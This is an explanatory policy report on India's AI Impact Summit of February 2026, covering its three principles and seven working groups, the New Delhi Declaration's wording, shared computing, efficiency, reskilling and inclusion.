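# India's AI Impact Summit 2026: the three sutras, the seven chakras and what they produced

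## What were the sutras and chakras, and who decided on them?

The AI Impact Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence that India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, which funds computing power, data, skills and safety projects. The organisers built the summit around three principles, called sutras, and seven themes, called chakras. Each chakra had its own intergovernmental working group, which prepared documents, platforms or networks for the summit. Governments then endorsed a short closing statement, the New Delhi Declaration, with one passage for each chakra.

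The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of the most advanced AI systems to the practical effects of AI. Attendance also grew, from 27 countries in 2023 to more than a hundred in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. India was the first host from the Global South, the summit documents' phrase for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no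 permanent secretariat and no settled way of choosing hosts. Each host can therefore largely set its own agenda, as India did with the sutras and chakras.

### The three sutras

A sutra is literally a thread in Sanskrit, and by extension a guiding principle. IndiaAI defined the three in a background note before the summit:

- **People.** AI must serve humanity in all its diversity. The note divides this into human development, inclusive systems (multilingual, gender-equitable, accessible) and safe and trusted deployment.
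- **Planet.** Developers should make AI less hungry for resources, and people should use it for climate resilience, environmental protection and scientific discovery.
- **Progress.** Countries should share the benefits of AI fairly. This means wider access to datasets, computing power and advanced models, and the use of AI in health care, education, governance and agriculture.

The seven chakras follow these definitions almost clause by clause. The three parts of People correspond to Human Capital, Inclusion, and Safe and Trusted AI. Planet covers Resilience and Science, which is why scientific research is grouped with energy use. Progress covers Democratizing AI Resources and Social Good.

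The definitions had shifted slightly by the eve of the summit. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing of 8 February, defined People as human-centric AI that safeguards rights, improves access to services and builds trust. It defined Planet as energy-efficient systems and support for climate action, and Progress as innovation, capacity building and productivity. The definition of Progress no longer included the promise of access to datasets, computing power and models, though the chakra devoted to it remained. The declaration is narrower still, and contains neither "rights" nor "climate".

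### The seven chakras

IndiaAI defines chakras as centres of focused energy and action. At the summit, the word meant both a theme and the working group behind it. India chaired every group, with foreign governments as co-chairs. The aims below condense the Press Information Bureau's wording.

| Chakra | Aim | Indian chair | Co-chair countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to AI skills and an inclusive transition for workers | T. G. Sitharam, former chairman of the All India Council for Technical Education | Not confirmed |
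| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that is inclusive by design and represents diverse communities | Rajesh Aggarwal, Chief Secretary of Maharashtra | Not confirmed |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparent, accountable AI with shared safeguards | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Sustainable AI that uses fewer resources | Pankaj Agarwal, Secretary, Ministry of Power | France (at first also the UAE) |
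| Science | Faster discovery and wider scientific collaboration through AI | Abhay Karandikar, Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Equitable access to the basic inputs of AI | Saurabh Garg, Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | AI that raises productivity and supports inclusive development | Debjani Ghosh, NITI Aayog | Netherlands, Indonesia |

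An earlier overview of the groups listed France and the United Arab Emirates as co-chairs for efficiency, but IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* lists only France.

Most of the Indian chairs were senior officials. Agarwal, Garg and Karandikar (whose profile is in IndiaAI's *Science Working Group*) were secretaries, the highest civil-service rank in an Indian ministry. Ghosh worked at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, but had earlier worked in industry. Her biography in IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* lists terms as president of Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, and as head of Intel in South Asia.

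### How India set the themes

The government began with a public consultation in June 2025 through MyGov, its website for citizens' suggestions, and received more than 600 responses. It also consulted more than 500 organisations and held sessions abroad. These totals indicate the consultation's reach, but not which suggestions changed the plan.

The summit's structure was in place by the time foreign governments met in the working groups. The Democratizing AI Resources group first met online on 6 November 2025, and the invitation, the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*, already contains the three sutras, the seven chakras and the group's title. The organisers set aside ten of the meeting's ninety minutes for presenting the group's priorities and deliverables, fifty-five for open discussion, and the rest for introductions and closing remarks. Delegates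 then had a week to send written comments on an "issue note" attached to the invitation. The note's three questions were how international cooperation could make AI resources more available and affordable, how countries could pool and share infrastructure, and what development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies could contribute.

Garg, who chaired the group, has described this process as bottom-up. In Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026), a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India, he said that the group started without prior assumptions about what to include and built its agenda from consultations and bilateral talks. This is hard to accept in full because the organisers had already written the issue note, in which they diagnosed an uneven concentration of computing infrastructure, good datasets, advanced models and talent. Garg listed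 the same four items when his interviewer asked what concerns the discussions had raised. Perhaps governments with little computing power simply agreed with the diagnosis, or India had heard it from them earlier.

The Safe and Trusted AI group worked in much the same way. In Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), Ravindran recalled that the base document for the group's guidance on AI governance borrowed principles from India's own guidelines, which a committee under him had drafted. Members revised the document over several rounds. He said they discussed wording and mechanisms, and that he and his Brazilian and Japanese co-chairs never disagreed about the substance. Carnegie Endowment also describes groups working from "zero drafts", the diplomatic term for a first text for others to amend. So India chose the themes and supplied at least some of the opening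 texts, which other governments then amended.

The Safe and Trusted AI group met in Chennai on 11 December, in a closed session that the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced alongside a day of pre-summit events. In January, Human Capital met in Guwahati on the 5th and 6th, Science in Mumbai on the 8th, and Economic Growth and Social Good in Lucknow on the 12th. The efficiency group met in Bengaluru on 20 January, according to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru*. The Inclusion group also met at IIT Hyderabad before the summit. The organisers presented the groups' deliverables on the summit's third day, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey*, and the leaders met the next day. The Democratizing AI Resources group had fifteen weeks between the first online session and the leaders' meeting.

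### Who sat in the groups, and who did not

The organisers invited governments and international organisations to join the groups, and companies were not members. Ravindran said his group had no companies, only country representatives and international organisations. Garg said that in his group, academic institutions and "knowledge partners" also worked alongside the states.

That rule kept companies from being members, but the groups still heard from industry. The National e-Governance Division's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* said industry experts would take part, and AI Spectrum India reported that some attended the Hyderabad meeting too. Ravindran said that when his group suggested the Trusted AI Commons, a planned shared repository of tools for testing AI systems, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea.

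The number of governments involved is less clear than official statements suggest. The Press Information Bureau counted over 100 countries across the seven groups. IIT Madras reported that an IndiaAI Mission director told the Chennai meeting that each group drew experts from 112 countries and international organisations. Garg said more than 30 countries participated in his group. The larger figures probably cover everyone who engaged with any of the groups, and Garg's is the better guide to how many governments worked on a particular text.

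Criticism of who was heard has focused on the summit itself. Critics writing in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the Leaders' Plenary and the CEO Roundtable, both held on 19 February, put multinational companies on a par with sovereign governments, while civil society, labour leaders and human rights defenders had no platform of equal rank. There is good evidence for the first claim. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at the plenary, and Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* also summarises contributions from Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Fujitsu. On the second, Hickok and colleagues report that organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

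Hickok and colleagues ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, and they credit India with accrediting civil society sessions and placing them in the main programme. Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds that this was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But Hickok and colleagues complain that none of this connected to decisions. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, is harsher. He sees both the Paris and New Delhi summits as trade events meant mainly to attract private investment, and notes that India expected more than $200 billion of it over two years.

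The chairs' accounts partly answer the objection. Companies had no vote on the groups' documents, and Garg said his group held separate consultations with people outside the official process, including civil society organisations. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group, says it took part in three consultations run by chairs, on human capital, efficiency and AI resources. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune (2026) that the photographs made the summit look as if it was about Silicon Valley, but that away from the cameras he found a real appetite for open-source and sovereign AI. These are fair points about the preparation, but they don't answer the objection about 19 February. Consultation is also weaker than membership, because an organisation that gives its views to a chair cannot delay a text it dislikes.

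### What governments endorsed

The New Delhi Declaration, formally the AI Impact Summit Declaration, is a separate document from the BRICS New Delhi Declaration of September 2026. The official text (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) consists of a preamble, seven short passages and a conclusion. It is voluntary and non-binding, so a government that endorses it may ignore it without breaching any obligation. Some form of the word "voluntary" appears in each of the seven passages.

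What a government did accept depends on the verbs. Ten deliverables appear in the text, and the endorsers "take note of" seven of them:

- the charter on spreading access to AI resources
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of use cases
- the network of scientific institutions
- the platform on social empowerment
- the principles for reskilling
- the playbook on workforce development
- the playbook on resilient infrastructure

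"Takes note of" is about the least enthusiastic wording available in diplomatic drafting. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a government that takes note of a charter acknowledges only that it exists.

The endorsers "recognize" the other three. They recognize "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, together with its guidance note, which is stronger than taking note, but they don't promise to use or pay for either. Their strongest wording is on efficiency, where they recognize that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems. They don't use stronger verbs such as "adopt" or "endorse" for any deliverable, and the conclusion commits them only to "advancing our shared aspirations".

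People close to the outcome often describe it in stronger terms than the declaration uses. Garg, for example, said in Singh and Garg that his group's charter "was adopted" and is part of the final declaration. The declaration does mention the charter, but governments only took note of it as a voluntary framework. The platform he named as the group's second outcome does not appear in the declaration. The declaration also renamed two of the chakras, changing Inclusion for Social Empowerment to Access for Social Empowerment and Safe and Trusted AI to Secure and Trusted AI. Hickok and colleagues fault the declaration for leaving out human rights and for having no mechanism to track whether anyone carries out the voluntary commitments.

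The list of endorsers grew after the summit from an initial 88 countries and international organisations. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (Sharma, 2026) gave 89 on 23 February. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also lists 89: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, later gave 91. The Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92, 90 of them countries. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala were added after the list of 89. The current list includes China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

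The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the text, a year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures for global AI governance. The two texts fit that reading. The Paris declaration aimed, among other things, to avoid concentration in the AI market, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The New Delhi text has no such aim, and its endorsers recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" in the passage on security.

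## How did the summit propose to share computing power, scientific tools and efficient AI?

Three of the seven working groups dealt with the chips, data, research facilities, electricity and water that AI depends on. They produced a charter, a plan for a sharing platform, a plan for a network of scientific institutions, a set of efficiency principles and an infrastructure playbook. All are voluntary, and none obliges a government or company to supply chips, data or money. The cheap computing power that Indian officials presented as a model comes from a programme India built for its own researchers and start-ups.

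### The charter on access to AI resources

The Democratizing AI Resources group addressed the concentration of AI's basic inputs in a few countries. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In an op-ed covered in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb of MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* attributes the summits' turn from safety to diffusion partly to the fear of exclusion that such disparities produce.

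In the group's issue note, the Government of India proposed treating computing power, datasets, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and skilled talent as global public goods. The precedent was digital public infrastructure. The group's chair, Saurabh Garg, gives India's Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payment network as examples (Singh and Garg).

That precedent fits data and models better than it fits chips. Anyone can copy an open dataset or model at almost no cost, and the owner still has it. An hour on a GPU, the specialised chip that does most AI computing, goes to one user, and somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity.

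The group's formal answer was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the declaration, as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, the endorsers give the charter three purposes:

- **Promote access to foundational AI resources.** These are the four inputs in the issue note.
- **Support locally relevant innovation.** Garg said at the summit that most countries want "agency in AI" as well as access, meaning systems that reflect their own priorities, languages and social conditions.
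- **Strengthen resilient AI ecosystems.** The issue note connects resilience with less concentration, since a wider spread of infrastructure would reduce systemic risks and make supply chains sturdier.

The sentence ends with the condition "while respecting national laws", which leaves each country's data rules and export controls as they were.

Governments only took note of the charter, so it commits nobody to supply chips, data or money. Garg's keynote, in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), includes no quantity of chips, budget or donor for it.

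People at the summit disagreed about the word "diffusion". Sharma welcomes it, arguing that long-term economic advantages come from spreading a general-purpose technology. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds public-interest AI, compared AI diffusion to trickle-down economics, in which a few places get the capacity and everybody else waits for the benefits. Dhar was attacking how technology executives talk about new data centres, and he did not mention the charter. But his objection applies to any plan for diffusion that has no institution to carry it out.

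The group's planned platform, MAITRI, is the nearest thing to such an institution. The name, Hindi for friendship, stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg described a modular system that countries could adopt and customise. Researchers and innovators would use it to find computing power, datasets that comply with national laws, and open models. At another session, covered in Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network*, he also included talent. The platform is partly meant to make better use of existing computers. When a moderator asked whether India would ration its public compute or price it differently for public-interest users, Garg said the focus was on "intelligent prioritization" but did not explain who would set the priorities.

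By December 2026 the charter was public and appeared on the list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. MAITRI is not on that list. It was still at an early stage in May, when Garg said the real work was only beginning.

### Could other countries copy India's subsidised compute?

India subsidises computing power through its own IndiaAI Compute Portal, which gives users access to more than 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs, Google's equivalent chips. The Press Information Bureau puts the price at under Rs 100 an hour, roughly one US dollar, compared with a global rate of more than Rs 200.

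A start-up that needs 64 GPUs for 30 days to train a language model would use 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 GPU-hours. This would cost less than Rs 4.61 million on the portal and more than Rs 9.21 million at the global rate. The Bureau doesn't specify which chips the two rates refer to, and prices differ a lot between chip generations, so a saving of half is only a rough guide.

The price is low because the government pays part of it. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about Rs 104 billion) over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau. On the summit's second day, a minister announced that another 20,000 GPUs would follow within weeks.

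Other countries can copy the method, but unless India also pays for foreign users, each government would have to fund its own subsidy. Many of the countries with the least compute also have the least money to spend.

The amounts involved may be smaller than talk of a global divide suggests, though. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur who has built an index of compute demand, told the summit session that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has about 5% of that. Less than 1% of India's stock, 285 GPUs running day and night, would supply the whole amount. If India sold those hours at its domestic price and bore a subsidy of Rs 100 on each, it would spend about Rs 250 million a year, a little over 1% of the mission's average annual budget.

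Gitau's figure is probably a minimum, since she described it as what Africa needs to start computing well. She said the company Cassava is installing 2,000 GPUs for Africa, which at full use would deliver seven times her annual figure. The number of chips therefore seems to be only part of the problem, and it is unclear whether anyone can use them fully. Nigeria ranks highest on her index of demand, but its power supply and institutions make it a difficult place to invest. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand half idle because countries lack data and models in their own languages.

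Distance would hardly affect the start-up in the example, because its job would run in one data centre for a month. Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute, but such delays matter for live services or for a single training run split between two countries. A harder obstacle, which Seow also raised, is that many countries require companies to process data within their borders. He suggested that organisations pool their demand and negotiate lower prices from cloud providers together. MAITRI could help with that even if India never subsidised a foreign user.

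Data and models are easier to share between countries than GPU-hours. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's data platform, holds more than 7,400 datasets and 273 AI models across 20 sectors. India could open much of this to other countries at little cost, as far as licences and privacy law allow. The models and software tools would probably be more useful abroad than the datasets, because AIKosh concentrates on Indian data and a Kenyan health service, for example, needs Kenyan records. Tisné called the slow progress on ways to share personal data without giving up privacy "a complete tragedy", and he wanted far more of the effort now going into compute to go into solving that problem.

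### The network of scientific institutions

In the Science group's brief, IndiaAI identified similar problems of unequal access to compute, fragmented data systems and uneven research capacity. It added that limited reproducibility and transparency make research results less reliable. The group wanted openness, reproducibility and safety to become "default norms" in science that uses AI. Scientists, technologists and policymakers discussed these aims at the group's Mumbai meeting, according to the National e-Governance Division's *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda*.

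The remedy was the International Network of AI for Science Institutions. Singapore co-chaired the group with Canada, and the fullest short description is in Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The network is virtual and runs on a digital platform that connects universities and companies. Singapore lists six objectives:

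- build an active and inclusive community around AI for science
- share best practices and use cases
- strengthen research ecosystems
- enable "resource pooling, open science outputs, and equitable access"
- widen participation
- encourage lasting research partnerships and links to funding

Only the fourth of these involves sharing anything beyond knowledge and contacts, and it leaves open what members would pool. The declaration's phrase, "AI research capabilities", could mean GPU time, datasets, software or staff. The difference matters because a laboratory can give away code and still use it, but if it lends GPU time, its own researchers have to wait. The last objective, links to funding, would help members find money but not provide it.

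Reproducibility was central to the brief but appears in neither Singapore's objectives nor the declaration. Singapore's objectives still include open science. In the declaration, governments instead stress removing barriers to research infrastructure and speeding up the "impactful adoption" of AI.

Neither text names a member institution. Singapore's ministry wrote that the summit had endorsed the network's establishment, but in the declaration governments only took note of it. By December 2026 IndiaAI had included the network's document in its list of outcomes, but it is unclear whether any institution had pooled anything through the network.

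### The efficiency principles and the playbook

The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency group worked on AI's environmental and resource demands, which giving everyone more compute would increase. IndiaAI warned in the group's brief that data centres could use nearly 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, and that AI adds to carbon emissions and water shortages. Resource-heavy systems are also unviable in many parts of the Global South. The proposed remedy was to make efficiency a design goal, with lighter models, better-organised computation and sustainable infrastructure.

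The group put this approach into the Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient Artificial Intelligence. In the declaration's passage on efficiency, governments stress energy-efficient AI, and affordable AI that may widen access and speed up local innovation. They set no target for energy use, no common way to measure it and no requirement to report it. The principles were public by December 2026, and any effect will depend on whether governments or companies choose to apply them.

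The group's other document, the *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), is much more concrete. As the consultancy Dalberg explains in *Can AI and climate resilience advance hand in hand?*, the firm wrote the playbook and launched it at the summit. The playbook starts from two constraints.

One constraint is a shortage of clean and reliable power. AI data centres need electricity 99.999% of the time, which wind and solar can't provide without storage or other sources. A very large data centre takes six months to three years to build, while the transmission lines and grid connections for wind or solar power can take a decade or more. The other constraint is location, because companies put data centres near users and good network connections, often close to cities already short of water. According to Dalberg, 43% of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress.

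Dalberg's solutions cover five layers, on the argument that savings are largest when planners coordinate them:

| Layer | What Dalberg recommends |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI | Decide what the system is for, and how fast and reliable it must be, before buying compute |
| Models | Prefer compact models for specific tasks, and train them efficiently |
| Data centres | Choose sites, hardware and cooling with local energy and water in mind |
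| Power grid | Buy clean power and adjust demand to what the grid can supply |
| Policies and standards | Set guidance on transparency and performance, and plan energy and AI together |

The case for small models is the most useful part for poorer countries. Dalberg estimates that they cost 10 to 30 times less to run than oversized general-purpose models, and cites UNESCO research in which tailored small models cut energy use by up to 90%. Egypt's government uses compressed Arabic language models on national infrastructure to automate public services. These savings apply to narrow tasks, and a country that needs the abilities of a leading model won't get them from a small one. Some of the evidence is also old. Dalberg praises BloombergGPT, a financial model, for being about a third of the size of "frontier models like GPT-3", which OpenAI released in 2020.

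The playbook also sorts countries into four types. "AI-Energy Accelerators" would use demand from AI to bring forward investment in clean power and grids. "AI Scalers" would focus on efficiency because their infrastructure is limited. "Clean Power Players" would host data centres for other markets, and "AI Foundation Builders" would start with small models and services while building power and digital infrastructure. Dalberg offers the types as illustrations, and no government has to choose one.

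### Does India's data-centre growth fit the aim?

India's own plans are a hard test for the group. Under the heading "Measurable Outcomes in Efficient AI Development", the Press Information Bureau projects that the country's data-centre capacity will grow from about 960 MW to 9.2 GW by 2030. But capacity measures how much power data centres can draw, so an almost tenfold rise is evidence of growth but not of efficiency.

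Data centres with 9.2 GW of capacity would use about 81 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year if they ran constantly at full load, compared with about 8 TWh for 960 MW. Actual use would be lower, because data centres seldom run at full load. Dalberg puts consumption by all the world's data centres at 415 TWh in 2024 and about 945 TWh in 2030. Water use would grow too. A typical large AI data centre, with 100 MW of capacity, uses 280 million litres a year, so 9.2 GW of such centres would use about 26 billion litres. Dalberg notes that cooling takes more water in hot regions.

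Better chips and models would not cancel this growth, since the projection is already in units of power. They would let India do more computing with 9.2 GW, but it would still need that much electricity. Google's planned AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, will have a capacity of 1 GW, more than the projection's starting figure for the whole country. Google has committed Rs 1.25 trillion to it, about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) reports that many more data-centre commitments followed the summit.

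Much therefore depends on where the power comes from. Pankaj Agarwal, the group's chair, wrote in the playbook's foreword that AI infrastructure should strengthen and accelerate the energy transition. It could do so if data-centre companies helped to pay for new clean generation and grid connections. But Dalberg expects fossil fuels to meet much of the new demand in the near term, and Asian countries to remain more reliant on coal. By Dalberg's timings, a data centre can open years before the power line that would bring it wind or solar power. India's data-centre growth to 2030 is therefore likely to raise emissions first, even if it helps to pay for cleaner power later.

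### What happened to the climate language?

Most of the group's environmental vocabulary disappeared between its brief and the declaration.

| Subject | IndiaAI's brief for the group | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Enormous energy demand, with a projected share of world electricity | "Energy efficient AI systems" |
| Water | AI's water footprint in water-scarce regions | Only "natural resources" |
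| Carbon | Higher carbon emissions | Absent |
| Climate | AI that strengthens climate resilience | Absent |
| Sustainability | Sustainable systems and infrastructure | Absent |

In the brief's opening line, AI would strengthen the world's resilience to climate change. The declaration uses "resilience" more narrowly, to describe AI systems and their infrastructure. In the playbook, Dalberg still discusses emissions and the danger of locking in fossil fuels, but governments took note of the playbook only as "a reference resource".

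The Paris summit had gone further on climate a year earlier. Its statement has "sustainable" in the title, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. Perhaps the negotiators in New Delhi dropped the climate terms to win over the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, though the two texts alone are not enough to prove it.

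## What did the summit propose for workers, excluded groups and public services?

Three groups worked on how AI affects jobs and the services people depend on: Human Capital, Inclusion for Social Empowerment, and AI for Economic Growth and Social Good. They produced principles and a playbook on workers' skills, a plan for a platform on social empowerment, and a public collection of case studies called the Global AI Impact Commons. The governments' declaration addressed workers' training but not job loss. India presented its own AI services as examples, mostly citing figures on how much people use them, not on whether they help.

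### The reskilling principles and the playbook

The Human Capital group aimed to help workers move into new roles as AI changes their jobs, through an equitable system of AI training that the Press Information Bureau said would enable "smooth workforce transitions". The Bureau's definition of the People sutra also includes "equitable benefits across societies". This is a broader aim, because fair access to training does not guarantee that people will share fairly in what AI produces.

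The group's main text is the Voluntary Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI. Governments only took note of the principles in the declaration, but Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, reports that 24 countries and international organisations endorsed them separately. Endorsement is firmer support than taking note, but it came from only about a quarter of the 92 names on the declaration's list. Kulkarni also credits the group with A.N.A.V., a framework for managing workforces.

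The group's Equitable AI Transitions Playbook covers more than training. The International Labour Organisation, the UN agency for work, helped to develop it. *Mann ki Baat English Feb 2026* (2026), a booklet from the government's Central Bureau of Communication, describes it as a roadmap for protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI. In the declaration, governments refer to a "playbook on AI workforce development", which is presumably the same document, but that description leaves out workers' rights.

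By December 2026 the principles were on IndiaAI's public list of outcomes. It is unclear whether any government has used the playbook or changed a training programme because of the principles.

### Do the proposals cover job loss?

The declaration's passage on human capital covers only education, AI literacy, vocational training, training for public officials and public awareness of what AI can do. It doesn't mention redundancy, wages or income support. The official descriptions of the playbook go further on workers' rights, but they don't mention income support either.

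The Paris statement of 2025 covered more labour issues. Its signatories recognised a need for more shared knowledge about AI's effects on the job market, through a network of observatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Unlike the New Delhi text, it also mentioned working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between employers, unions and governments.

Training spreads the gains from AI only if it leads to better work. If AI lets each call-centre worker handle twice as many enquiries and the number of enquiries stays the same, the company needs half as many workers, and the savings go to its owners or customers. A course may help someone who lost her job find another, but she still has to pay rent while she studies. Lokmat Times reported that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, said at the summit that preparing for AI takes strong social protection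 systems as well as reskilling.

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, was more optimistic. According to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*, he told the audience not to expect "a massive negative impact of AI on jobs" and predicted that AI would create many more roles. Even if he is right and total employment rises, many of the people who lose their jobs may lack the skills for the new ones or live too far from them. A UNESCO assessment of India's readiness for AI, whose launch Krishnan attended, identified job disruption as a risk and recommended a national platform to help workers change jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform*.

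The evidence is too thin to settle the argument. *Labour Market Resilience in Focus*, from the National e-Governance Division, covers a summit session where participants discussed early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs more exposed to AI. At another session, Hector de Revoire of Microsoft warned that most evidence on employment comes from a few countries, especially the United States. Many emerging economies have no such data. Some companies at the summit pledged to publish figures on how people use their systems, which may help a little.

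In October, researchers at IIT Madras published a white paper on Indian jobs. They argue that AI rarely replaces a whole job and more often automates some of its tasks (IANS, *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs*, 2026). In some jobs AI now does most of the work and a person mainly checks the result, while in others the person still leads and uses AI as a tool. The researchers drew on evidence from outsourced business services, manufacturing, sanitation, finance, law and software, and every job in their sample had changed.

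A reskilling course in using AI suits a worker whose job AI speeds up, but it does much less for someone who now only checks AI's output, because the employer may soon need fewer people to check it.

*India AI Summit*, a critique from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, lists worker displacement among the issues that were "either marginal or absent" from more than 500 sessions. "Marginal" is fairer, given the sessions on jobs and the playbook. But the criticism fits the declaration, which does not mention job loss.

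### Can training reach India's informal workers?

Most Indian workers have no formal employer to provide retraining or redundancy pay. According to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), informal workers make up roughly 90% of the labour force and produce nearly half of GDP, largely without social protection. The Press Information Bureau puts their number at 490 million.

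India's training schemes are large by most standards but small beside that number. By July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission's free introductory course, YUVA AI for ALL, had 8.5 million enrolments, according to QS's *India's AI skills ambition*. Even if each enrolment were a different informal worker, the course would have reached under 2% of informal workers. Enrolments also include people who never finish. Another scheme, IndiaAI FutureSkills, supports a different group, 13,500 students ranging from undergraduates to doctoral researchers. Policy Circle's *India's AI challenge is a workforce skilling challenge* similarly argues that these schemes can build advanced talent but that retraining ordinary workers is harder.

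India is also setting up 570 AI Data Labs, which will teach people in smaller cities to label and organise data for AI systems. This work is more accessible than AI research, but its pay and conditions may be poor. IHRB says the summit neglected poor conditions in data supply chains.

### What does "inclusive by design" ask of a system?

The Inclusion group dealt with people whom AI systems serve badly because of their language, region or abilities. It proposed AI that is "inclusive by design", meaning that developers plan for these users from the start. The Press Information Bureau also wanted such systems to be safe and usable, and to clearly benefit vulnerable communities.

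On **language**, Charukeshi Bhatt argues in an essay in Singh et al. that developers should not only add more training text but also consider who produces a language, who digitises it and who helps collect the data. Some languages have several writing systems or none, and in others tone changes the meaning. A model with little exposure to a language may give fluent answers based on patterns from another language, and a farmer asking about local law or crops might not be able to tell. Bhatt also cites research from Africa in which native speakers found digitised versions of their languages alien, because the text came largely from formal sources such as legislation.

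Bhatt's argument is useful because it makes inclusion a matter of quality as well as fairness. Acting on it makes inclusion slower and more expensive, since somebody has to record how people actually speak and pay them for their time.

A service that can be used in only one way will rarely work for everyone with a disability. Voice helps people who are blind or can't read, but deaf people need text. Developers also have to ask whether women can reach the service and take part in building it. A pre-summit workshop, which IndiaAI lists among its related events, worked on a common framework for digital skills and on credentials that women from low-income and rural communities could carry from one job to another.

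### The platform on social empowerment

The group's deliverable was a voluntary platform for countries to share learning, knowledge and "scalable practices" on such systems. In the declaration, governments took note of "the development of" the platform, which implies that it did not yet exist. They gave it no name, budget or host.

The platform is probably the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which Singh et al. attribute to the Inclusion group. Kulkarni values the Alliance for giving institutional support to a subject that more commercial discussions of AI tend to neglect. By December 2026 IndiaAI had put the Alliance's document on its list of outcomes, but it is unclear whether members had exchanged anything through the Alliance.

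An exchange could save governments a lot of repeated work. A ministry building a voice service for people who can't read could learn which dialects another ministry's speech recognition missed. But that depends on members sharing their failures, which governments seldom do voluntarily.

### BHASHINI and the farmers' chatbot

India's main example of inclusive AI is BHASHINI, a government platform that provides translation and speech tools for public services. The Press Information Bureau says it supports more than 36 languages in text and 22 in voice, with over 350 language models. People who can't read need the voice version, which covers fewer languages. The focus on voice is common in India. A directory of 110 Indian start-ups and non-profits, released at the summit and covered in *New repository maps over 110 AI startups*, identifies voice and local languages as the main way to reach underserved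 people.

Kisan e-Mitra is narrower and easier to judge. The voice chatbot answers farmers' questions about PM-Kisan, a scheme of cash payments to landowning farming families. It works in 11 regional languages, answers more than 20,000 queries a day and had answered over 9.5 million by February 2026.

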